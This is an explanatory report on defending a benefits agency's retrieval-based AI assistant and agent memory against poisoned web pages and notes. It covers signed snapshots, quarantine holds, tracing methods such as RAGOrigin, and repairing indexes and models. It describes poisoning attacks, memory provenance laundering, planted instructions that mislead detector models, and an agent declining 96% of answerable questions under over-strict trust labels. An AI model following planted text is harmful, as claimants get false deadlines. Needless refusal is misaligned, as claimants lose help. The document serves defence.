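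The NSA and its partners point out that content credentials don't show that the text is true. A site that automatically signs whole pages will also sign strangers' comments, so publishers would do better to sign only the article.

Signing is more practical for the benefits agency than for a company that crawls the whole web. The company would lose most of its data if it rejected every unsigned page, but the agency takes pages from a limited number of councils. It could ask each council to sign a short file with its current rates and deadlines, and get the council's public key by phone or in person instead of from the website. An intruder who could edit only the web page then couldn't change the date the agency uses.

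## Can data that changes all the time be tracked and frozen?

Even a file that a council has signed goes out of date when the council changes its rules, so the benefits agency has to keep taking in new versions. A daily feed of web pages leaves time for checks, but there is almost no time when an assistant searches the web during a conversation, or when an AI agent writes a note for itself and reads it back a minute later.

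### Small signed updates

An agency can freeze changing data by treating each day's version as a new snapshot, without rebuilding or resending everything. *Search Is Not Retrieval* (2025) lists the usual steps: find the passages that an edit affects, delete their entries from the index, split and embed the new text, and update the links between passages and documents. It puts the time for such an update at under a second. Indexes that link passages into a graph can also take small updates. *EraRAG* (2025) reports answers about as good as those from a full rebuild, with up to 77.5% less graph-building time than the next best method.

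The publisher signs each change together with its result. If Δₜ is the list of passages removed and added in update t, and Sₜ is the corpus afterwards, the signature covers

(t, hash of manifest t − 1, Δₜ, Merkle root of Sₜ)

The verifier confirms that it holds snapshot t − 1, makes the changes, recomputes the root and compares it with the signed one. A match verifies the whole corpus, including the documents the update didn't change. When 40 documents change, the update contains about 1.1 megabytes of vectors, compared with 287 megabytes for the full set. The agency should still publish a full snapshot every week or so. Otherwise a new server would have to replay months of updates, and couldn't finish if one were missing.

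The agency could sign an update every minute, but at three minutes per document, an editor needs two hours to read 40 changed documents.

### Holding each page for 48 hours

To keep out short-lived false edits, the agency can quarantine each new version of a page for 48 hours, fetch the page again, and admit the version only if the text is unchanged. It can then release the admitted pages once a day at 03:00.

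| Time | Council changes its deadline | Intruder changes the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | Fetcher saves the new text | Fetcher saves the false text |
| Tuesday 16:00 | Page stays the same | Council restores the correct text |
| Wednesday 10:00 | Copies match, so the page is admitted | Copies differ, so the agency discards the false text |
| Thursday 03:00 | Assistant gets the new deadline | Assistant still has the correct deadline |

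The genuine change is 65 hours old at release. With a hold of H hours and a release every R hours, a change is between H and H + R hours old when it is released, or 48 to 72 hours here. If the fetcher visits each page only once a day, the change may also wait up to 24 hours to be fetched, so it could reach the assistant nearly four days after the council made it.

That delay is usually acceptable for a yearly grant deadline, or for a benefit rate that the government announces weeks before it takes effect. It is too long for news that an office has closed for the day, or that an emergency fund has opened after a flood. The agency can reduce the harm because the first fetch already shows that the page has changed. While the new version is in quarantine, the assistant can tell claimants that the council has recently edited the page and give them the link, without repeating the new text.

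False text that stays up for more than two days gets past the hold. The hold also delays the council's correction, so the false deadline stays in the assistant for about two more days unless an editor blocks it.

Fetching a page at random times makes frontrunning harder, and fetching it more than once makes it harder still. If the false text is up for a fraction p of the time, the chance that n fetches at independent random times all capture it is pⁿ. For text that is up a quarter of the time, three fetches cut the chance from 25% to 1.6%.

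The rule can help an attacker who wants the agency to keep old information. If the attacker changes a few words on the page every day, no version lasts 48 hours, so the assistant keeps last winter's deadline. A harmless visitor counter would have the same effect. The agency should compare only the main text and alert an editor when a page fails three times in a row.

Software developers use similar delays. Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates to the components a program uses, has offered a "cooldown" for new releases since July 2025. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found 135 early adopters among 1,462 popular projects. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 adoptions whose reasons were known, and nearly two-thirds of the general delays were seven days.

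That is weak evidence that seven days is the right length. Many of these projects added the delay after an automated warning, and Tanaka and colleagues did not measure whether the delay stopped any attacks. A council's page also gets less scrutiny during the wait than popular software does, and catching an error may depend on one resident noticing the wrong date and calling.

### Releasing text before the checks finish

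Some feeds, such as news or market data, lose most of their value within minutes. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* tests a compromise in which new text becomes searchable at once but disappears at a deadline unless it has passed its checks. A separate timer enforces the deadline, so a queue of unchecked items can't delay it.

The researchers planted false passages among 600 newsgroup posts and made the checking program fall several seconds behind. The table gives the median number of times that searches returned a planted passage:

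| Rule | Planted passages returned | When harmless text appeared |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 49 | At once |
| Check first, then release | 0 | After 6.3 seconds |
| Release at once, remove if the check fails | 34 | Within 3 milliseconds |
| The same, but hide after one second if still unchecked | 7 | Within 3 milliseconds, then hidden for about 5 seconds |

Unchecked text stays visible for at most T + δ, where T is the deadline and δ is the time the search takes to apply it. In one database set-up, δ was about 0.4 seconds, which adds about 40% to a one-second deadline. When the checking program kept up, the deadline made no difference.

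In these tests, the researchers assumed that the checks always reached the right verdict. They also tried a real detector, which caught 125 of 128 false passages of the kind it was tuned on. It caught only 4 of 64 when the attacker added natural-sounding text, and it refused 65 of 320 harmless posts. A deadline can't remove false text that has already passed the check.

More time for checks may not help if the detector examines only the documents. In *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026), the best detector of this kind caught 4.2% of coordinated attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. It missed the rest because a cluster of planted documents looked much like a genuine new topic. A detector that also used data on which questions people asked caught all of the attacks at the same false alarm rate. An agency should therefore keep monitoring new passages after release, especially any that suddenly appear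 in many answers.

The benefits agency has little reason to release text before checking it. Automatic checks took a few seconds in these tests, and a claimant can wait that long for a new page.

### Recording what a live search reads

An assistant with live search reads pages that nobody at the agency has approved. Suppose a claimant asks whether the Northmere office is open today and the assistant opens three pages. For each page, the software can save the address, the time, a hash and a copy of the text the model received. If the answer is wrong, staff can then find out whether a page was wrong or the model misread it.

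The record supports an audit but doesn't prevent problems, since the model uses the page within seconds of the software saving it. The agency also makes the record itself, so a claimant may suspect that staff changed it later. Putting the hash in a transparency log the same day would remove most of that suspicion. The copy matters more than the hash because the page may be gone by the time of the audit, and because a site can send different text to an AI system than to a person's browser.

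Storage is cheap at this scale. A thousand conversations a day, with five pages each and 20 kilobytes of text per page, come to about 36 gigabytes a year. Protecting privacy is harder, because anyone who reads a list of searches about debt or disability can learn a lot about the claimant. The agency should limit who can read the records and decide when to delete them.

AI companies give developers some of the necessary information. OpenAI's developer guide *Web search* describes a log of each search, usually with the queries, and of the pages that reasoning models open. Developers can also request every address the model consulted, often a longer list than the answer's citations. For text searches, the guide doesn't describe a hash, time of reading or full copy of each page, so developers who need those have to get them another way.

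The result from Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* includes the address, the text and the time of retrieval, so a developer can compute a hash and save everything. The hash would cover the text that Anthropic extracted, not the original web page, so it wouldn't match a hash of an archive's copy. Anthropic also warns that the tool caches results and may not return the latest version.

Developers can also have a model search only stored pages. OpenAI offers live, cached and disabled modes, with live as the default. *Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a middle option that OpenAI added to its coding agent, Codex, in June 2026. The agent can search live but can open only addresses that OpenAI's server approves.

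A stored copy is not always a good record. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* says that results may not show when OpenAI saved a page, and advises against using the service for "audit-grade evidence". It also warns that stored pages can contain false information or malicious instructions. Because OpenAI decides when to refresh the pages, the agency can't treat them as its own frozen snapshot.

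### Comparing new pages with the last answer

Software can also use earlier results to judge new ones. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, presented a defence of this kind at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. A language model first writes a short answer from each page the search returns. A second model scores how far each pair of answers agree or conflict. The program then labels each page yᵢ = 1 (keep) or 0 (discard) so as to minimise

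E(y) = Σᵢ [yᵢFᵢ + (1 − yᵢ)Sᵢ] + Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ|yᵢ − yⱼ|

Sᵢ is the strength of the case for keeping page i, and it is higher if the page ranks high and agrees with the other pages. Fᵢ is the strength of the case for discarding page i, based on its conflicts with the other pages. Mᵢⱼ is the agreement between pages i and j, so the penalty for keeping one and discarding the other is larger when they agree.

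The previous answer joins the comparison as if it were another page. Its case for being kept is

S = πL / [πL + (1 − π)(1 − L)]

where π is how well it agreed with the pages it came from and L is how well it agrees with the new ones. If last week's answer of 31 March had π = 0.8 and this week's pages give L = 0.3, S is 0.63. If L falls to 0.1, S falls to 0.31, and the program is more likely to drop the old answer.

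Chen and colleagues tested this on 500 questions whose correct answers change over time, with 50 web pages per search. When a false page was ranked first, RADAR was right 64% of the time and gave the attacker's answer 18% of the time, compared with 26% and 53% for an ordinary system that kept all earlier pages. With no attack, RADAR was right 74% of the time, but a rival method that carried forward only its last answer was right 83% of the time.

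Like other methods that look for agreement, RADAR would be less useful for a fact with only one source, such as the heating-grant deadline. It keeps about a kilobyte per question, compared with tens of megabytes for methods that store the old pages. But an auditor needs those pages, so an agency that uses RADAR should store them anyway.

### Notes that an agent writes for itself

An agent's memory changes during use, so it can't be fully read-only. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia explains in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) that an agent may act on a note weeks after an attacker planted it, in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with.

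Software can record where each note came from. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a system that saves which agent created a note, how the note arrived, the agent's trust level at the time, and every later change. A signature can protect these fields, but *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a hijacked plug-in with permission to write can also sign false notes.

*Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi's August 2026 paper, measures how much such labels help. It uses LongMemEval, a test in which the answer to each question is hidden in about 50 chat sessions. Karunanidhi stored each exchange as a note, about 250 per question. The corpus also included 360 false notes, three per question, which made up about 1.2% of the total. For every question, a false note ranked first, and false notes took three of the 15 places in the model's input.

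In the first experiment, only the false notes had the untrusted label, so the label gave away which notes were false. Karunanidhi therefore built two more corpora and tested the ranking on them with its stronger weights, since the default ones had barely helped:

| Corpus | Notes labelled untrusted | Accuracy without ranking by origin | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The false notes only | 30% | 47.5% |
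| M | The false notes and many harmless ones | 32% | 70% |
| N | The true notes containing the answers, with no attack | 86% | 4% |

Corpus M shows that the ranking can work when most untrusted notes are honest. But none of those honest notes contained an answer, so removing them also removed distractions. The 70% figure is therefore probably too optimistic.

In corpus N, the search found the needed notes for 99% of questions without the ranking, and for none with it. The agent declined to answer in 96% of cases, which is safer than inventing a deadline but doesn't help the claimant. Few real systems would have all their answers in untrusted notes. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so a system with a tenth of its evidence in such notes would lose about a tenth of its answers. An attacker could cause this loss by getting a good source labelled untrusted.

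Karunanidhi's proposal to limit how many places untrusted notes can fill is untested, and the limit would need to be low. The three false notes cut accuracy to 30% while filling only a fifth of the places, so a limit of three would not have helped.

All this assumes that the labels are right. An agent often condenses its notes, and the summary can lose the label of the web page it drew on. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this laundering. In one test with a small model, 99% of cases ended with the summary giving outside content too much authority, although the attack succeeded immediately in only 8%. Filtering by source after the summary didn't work because the source was already lost.

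*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes two other routes of attack: a trusted tool can repeat the attacker's text, or the attacker can plant several notes that seem to confirm each other. In Louck's remedy, the software labels each item by the channel it arrived through and gives a summary the lowest trust level among its sources. Only independent trusted parties, or the user approving a specific action, can raise that level. A computer check of all 3,270 states of a simplified model found no way for untrusted content to authorise an important action by itself. The check does not cover an agent that only repeats a false deadline.

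Writing a note confidently shouldn't raise its trust level. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) recommends scoring the note's origin and content separately and using the lower score.

Another approach is to check a memory when the agent needs it. GitHub (2026) stores each memory of its Copilot coding agents with references to the lines of code that support it, and tells the agent to read those lines before relying on the memory. Memories expire after 28 days. When GitHub planted false memories, the agents found the contradictions and corrected them in every test case. But the planted references pointed to irrelevant or missing code, so the tests didn't cover an attacker who can also change the code.

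This suits the benefits agency well. A note about the heating-grant deadline should refer to a passage in the signed corpus, and the assistant should read the current passage before answering. A claimant's statement that they have two children has no source in the corpus, so the assistant should label it as coming from the claimant and use it only for that claimant.

### Frozen or fresh?

Supporters of freezing data argue that checks take time and can't protect anyone who has already received a false answer. Staff can test a fixed corpus before release and reproduce an answer when someone complains, but they can't do either reliably if the pages may change between two questions.

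Those who favour fresh data reply that an outdated answer is also wrong. A claimant who misses a deadline because the assistant's data was three days old is as badly off as one misled by an intruder. Delays also hold back corrections and security fixes. GitHub's engineers considered cleaning up stored memories in advance, but judged that this would be complex and expensive, and that agents would still have to handle later changes.

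A delay matters much more for data that changes often. If a page changes c times a year and each change arrives D days late, the assistant's copy is out of date for roughly cD/365 of the year, as long as the delays don't overlap. With a three-day delay, that is 1.6% for a page that changes twice a year and 43% for one that changes every week. The agency also needs to know how many false edits page owners remove during the hold. A council with one web editor may take much longer to remove them than Wikipedia's volunteers.

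The agency can measure both by running the 48-hour hold for three months without letting it affect the assistant. Staff would count the edits that councils reversed within 48 hours, the genuine changes that the hold would have delayed, and the claimants who asked about those pages during the delay. They might find that the hold would have given hundreds of people the wrong opening hours without stopping any false edits. The agency could then drop the hold for opening hours but keep it for deadlines, where one wrong date can make someone lose the grant.

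## How do the records help to find and undo the damage after an attack?

Delays and checks can't keep out every false edit, so the benefits agency must also be able to find and fix the cause of a wrong answer. Suppose the assistant tells a claimant on 4 November that the winter heating grant is open until 30 April. On 14 April, the claimant complains that the council has just refused their claim because the real deadline was 31 March.

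### From the answer back to its source

The agency's log of answers lists the five passages the model received on 4 November and their source, snapshot 212. One passage gives the deadline as 30 April. It matches the copy in the signed snapshot, so nobody altered it in the live database. Its provenance record leads to the saved page and then to the page as the fetcher received it, which also gives 30 April. The error therefore came from the council's website.

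The record lists J. Okafor as the approver, but Okafor only approved an accurate copy of a page that was already wrong. Staff should still check the login records for Okafor's account and ask the council who edited the page.

If the passage had differed from the signed copy, staff would have looked for whoever wrote to the database instead.

All this depends on logs that someone set up before the attack:

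| What staff need to know | What the agency must already keep | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What the model received | For each answer, the time, question, reply, snapshot number, passages in order, and versions of the model and its instructions | Staff have to repeat the search and hope for the same result |
| Whether those passages were the approved ones | Signed manifests and the files they cover | Staff can't tell a bad source from tampering in the live database |
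| Where the text came from | Provenance records and the pages as fetched | The trail ends at the agency's own copy |
| Who let it in or changed it | Approvals, logins, uses of the signing key and writes to the database | Staff have an account name at best |

The complaint arrived 161 days after the answer, so a log that kept entries for only 30 days would no longer have had the relevant ones. The agency should keep these records until the time for appeals has passed.

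An organisation should also keep its records away from the people they might incriminate. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say that an insider with privileged access can abuse logs and block a rollback, and they list separation of duties as one of the defences. For example, the database administrator should not be able to delete the log of database writes or the old snapshots.

### Forward to the other answers

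Next, the agency needs to find everyone else who got the wrong date. Staff follow the provenance records forwards from the council's page to everything made from it, such as the condensed guide to winter payments. They then search the log for answers that drew on any of these items. The false passage first appears in snapshot 212 and is still there in snapshot 373, so it was in use for 161 days. If there were a thousand conversations a day and one in 200 retrieved the passage, the search would return about 800.

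Some of those replies will be harmless, because a question about who qualifies for the grant may bring up the same passage but get a reply that doesn't mention the date. Staff can search the replies for "30 April", then read the rest for phrases like "you still have time".

This search misses people who were harmed because the model did not receive the right passage. If an attacker moved a vector so that the correct page stopped appearing, there may be no false passage to search for. To find these cases, staff can rerun the logged questions against a corrected snapshot and compare the retrieved passages. Comparing the replies would be less useful because a model may word its answer differently each time.

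Many claimants will have used the assistant without giving a name, so the agency can't write to them. It can publish a notice and ask the council to accept late claims from people who were misled. It could also let users leave an email address for corrections.

### When the logs do not settle it

The log records which passages the model received, but not which ones caused the answer. If three of the five passages mention April, staff may have to work out which one misled the model. If the log of answers is missing, they have to start from the complaint alone.

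Asking a model which passages it used for a wrong answer is not a reliable enough way to find planted texts. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried this in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), it missed 17–33% of the texts planted by PoisonedRAG, an attack that combines the target question with a false statement.

Their own method, RAGForensics, starts from a question and the wrong answer that a user reported:

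1. It retrieves the top five passages for the question.
2. It shows each passage to a language model, with the question and the answer, and asks whether the passage tries to induce that answer. The prompt tells the model to ignore whether the answer is correct.
3. It removes every passage that gets a "yes" and searches again, so that other passages take their places.
4. It stops when it has five passages that got a "no".

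The researchers tested RAGForensics on three question sets and three attacks, with 50 wrong answers for each combination and five planted texts per question. It classified 97.4–99.6% of the texts correctly, missing at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagging at most 2.7% of the harmless ones. It did almost as well when the attacker added the correct answer to the planted text to disguise it.

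The model that makes the judgment is the weak point, because a planted text can contain instructions aimed at that model. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), by several of the same researchers, showed this problem by retesting RAGForensics against four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. On two question sets, RAGForensics missed 54–87% of the planted texts.

Their newer method, RAGOrigin, relies less on a model's judgment. It ranks all passages by similarity to the question and runs them through the answering system in groups of five. It keeps adding groups until only half of the groups tested produce the wrong answer. If the first group gives the wrong answer, 30 April, and the second does not, it stops with ten candidates. If the first two groups give 30 April and the next two do not, it stops with 20.

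Each candidate u then gets three scores. ES is the similarity between its vector and the question's. SC measures how well a small language model can predict the question from the passage, and GC how well it can predict the wrong answer from the passage and the question. RAGOrigin puts the scores on a common scale and averages them:

RS(u) = [ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)] / 3

A clustering program splits the candidates into two groups by this average, and RAGOrigin flags the group with the higher scores, so nobody has to guess beforehand how many texts the attacker planted.

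The tests covered 15 attacks and seven datasets, including one with 16.7 million texts. In the main tests, RAGOrigin missed fewer than 1% of the planted texts and flagged at most 3% of the harmless ones. After the researchers removed the flagged texts, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost less than a tenth of a cent. ContextCite and AttriBoT, two general tools for measuring how much each text contributes to an answer, classified only 53–76% of texts correctly.

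These figures come from texts that attackers wrote to match a particular question. The agency's false date is on an otherwise genuine page, which would score highly for questions about the grant even with the right date. RAGOrigin would probably still point to that page, but the score would be weaker evidence of an attack.

Both methods also assume that the person reporting the error is honest. If someone reported the correct answer, 31 March, as wrong, the program would flag the genuine page. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in RAGOrigin and recommend that a person check the result. The agency should use such a program to choose which passages an editor reads first, and never to delete passages automatically.

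Staff should also rule out a mistake by the model itself. With RAGForensics, they can remove the flagged texts and ask the question again. If the wrong answer comes back, an attack on the corpus probably didn't cause it. With RAGOrigin, they ask the model the question without any passages and check whether it gives the same wrong answer. This check identified 97% of the errors the researchers had collected that didn't involve an attack.

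*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a way to narrow the search in a long document to a few sentences. The method looks for a set of sentences that reproduces the answer by itself, but gives a different answer if any sentence is removed. An editor can then check those sentences instead of reading a 40-page guide.

Staff can run all of these methods on a signed snapshot of the corpus as it stood on 4 November, which helps because today's corpus may no longer contain the passage.

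### Tying each answer to signed evidence

Researchers have paid much less attention to this work than to attacks. In their survey, Xu and colleagues counted 64 papers mainly about attacks and only four mainly about protecting, tracing or repairing the knowledge base. Another 52 propose defences that act later, such as filtering search results. Two of the four knowledge-base papers are RAGForensics and RAGOrigin. The other two, Proof-Carrying Answers and D-RAG, are designs for creating better evidence before anything goes wrong.

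Proof-Carrying Answers, a 2025 protocol by Shivani Shukla and Himanshu Joshi, binds cryptographic provenance to the path from the evidence to the answer, according to Xu and colleagues. *Policy-Governed RAG* (Le Ray, 2025) proposes something similar, with portable receipts that an auditor can check.

At the benefits agency, a receipt could contain hashes of the question, reply and passages, plus the snapshot number, the time and the agency's signature. A claimant who saved the receipt in November could prove in April what the assistant had told them, even if someone had since altered the agency's log. But the receipt would not show that the model had relied on the passages listed.

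It also wouldn't prove that the search was honest, because an outside company running the search could leave out the best passage and sign a receipt for the others. *VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the company prove that it searched the promised snapshot correctly without revealing the rest of the collection. The system works for one common type of index.

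*D-RAG*, by Andersen, Avalos and colleagues, replaces the central database with a system based on blockchains, which are append-only logs that several parties hold copies of. An earlier abstract, *Blockchain Based Privacy Preserving Framework for Distributed RAG*, describes specialised communities, each with its own database and a permissioned blockchain, which only approved members can join. If councils, charities and the agency all held copies of the log, no single administrator could rewrite the history of the heating-grant page unnoticed.

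That would be valuable if the partners didn't trust one another. An agency that manages its own corpus can get most of the same protection by giving outsiders a copy of its log's latest hash, which is much simpler to run.

### Repairing the index

Once the council has secured its website, the agency can repair the index. It could republish the contents of snapshot 211, the last one without the false date, under a new number. That takes minutes, but it also undoes 161 days of good updates. If 40 documents change each night, about 6,400 changes disappear, including the April increase in benefit rates.

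If only one page is bad, it is better to take the current corpus, remove the page and everything made from it, and publish the result as snapshot 374. Returning to an old snapshot makes more sense when staff catch an attack within hours or don't know what else the attacker changed.

If the attacker used a stolen staff account, the agency can combine the two. It starts from snapshot 211 and reapplies the later signed updates, except those the stolen account approved. If the account approved 600 of the 6,400 changes, editors reread those 600 and a program reapplies the rest. Editors also have to check any later change that built on one of the 600, such as a correction to a paragraph that is no longer there.

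### Repairing a trained model

A trained model is harder to repair than an index, and the surest way is to retrain it without the bad document. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's settings during training, so they can restart from the last one saved before they trained the model on that document. To find that checkpoint, they need a record of the order in which they fed data to the model.

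A checkpoint saves much less work when there are many bad documents. If n of them are spread at random through the training data, the first one appears on average a fraction

1 / (n + 1)

of the way through. With one bad document, that is halfway. With 250, the number that planted a backdoor in the study by Anthropic and its partners, it is 0.4% of the way through, so the developer has to repeat almost everything. Repair is far cheaper if the bad data entered only during assistant training, because the raw model is itself a clean checkpoint.

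*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes dividing the data into parts and training a separate model on each. The models vote on the answer, and to delete an item, the developer retrains only the model whose part contained it. With 20 parts, removing one document means redoing about a twentieth of the training, but removing 250 scattered documents would almost certainly mean retraining all 20 models. Developers also don't normally build a large language model out of separate models like this.

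Most research on unlearning therefore tries to adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. One method trains the model to get worse at predicting the unwanted text while keeping its performance on other text. This takes far less computation than retraining, but it is hard to tell whether the model has lost the information or only stopped showing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger tested this by retraining "unlearned" models on some of the removed facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the other removed facts.

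Pawelczyk and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), tried several unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of the poison, even with a fairly large computing budget and a list of the poisoned items that a real developer might not have.

Newer methods may do better, but a buyer shouldn't accept unlearning as a repair without tests that try to bring the behaviour back. The benefits agency could more easily switch to another supplier's model or an earlier version and put its test questions to the replacement.

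### Permanent records and the duty to delete

These repairs depend on records that nobody can erase, but some of the records contain personal data. The log of answers contains questions about debt and disability, the provenance records include editors' names, and a charity's guide may include a claimant's name. Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation to erase their data in many circumstances. Exceptions for some public tasks and for legal claims, among others, may let the agency keep what it needs for an appeal, but they don't justify keeping everything forever.

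The usual compromise is to store the data in an ordinary database and put only its hash in the permanent log. When the agency deletes the data, the log still shows that an entry existed. But a hash doesn't hide data that someone can guess. A British National Insurance number has two letters, six digits and a final letter from A to D, so there are at most

26² × 10⁶ × 4 ≈ 2.7 billion

possibilities. A modern graphics card can hash all of them in seconds and find the one that matches. The agency can prevent this by joining a long random value r to the data x and logging H(r ‖ x). Once it deletes both r and x, nobody can test guesses against the hash.

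Another compromise is to encrypt each entry with its own key and destroy the key when the agency has to delete the entry. The encrypted text stays in the log permanently, so this works only if no copy of the key survives in a backup and nobody ever breaks the encryption. Because there are doubts about some of today's cryptography, the random value is safer for records that will last decades.

Regulators accept these methods only in part. France's data protection authority, CNIL, wrote in 2018 that destroying the key or secret value comes close to the effect of erasure, but did not say that it always counts as erasure. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, warned in draft guidelines on blockchains in April 2025 that encrypted or hashed personal data generally remains personal data. It advised against putting personal data on a blockchain if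 that would conflict with data protection principles. An organisation also can't excuse itself by saying its technology makes deletion impossible.

The agency can avoid much of the conflict by leaving names out of the permanent log. To trace a wrong answer, it needs the question, the reply and the passages, but seldom needs to know who asked. The log can identify editors by number, with the list of names in a separate file that the agency can edit. Email addresses for corrections can go in another file, which the agency deletes when the appeal period ends.

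The agency can also delete a document from a signed snapshot if the publisher used a Merkle tree. If the charity's guide names a claimant, the agency can delete the guide from its stored copies and keep only the guide's hash. The other documents still pass their checks, because that hash is all that is needed from the guide to compute the same root. But if someone later complains about an answer based on the guide, the agency can show that the guide was in the snapshot but can no longer show what it said.
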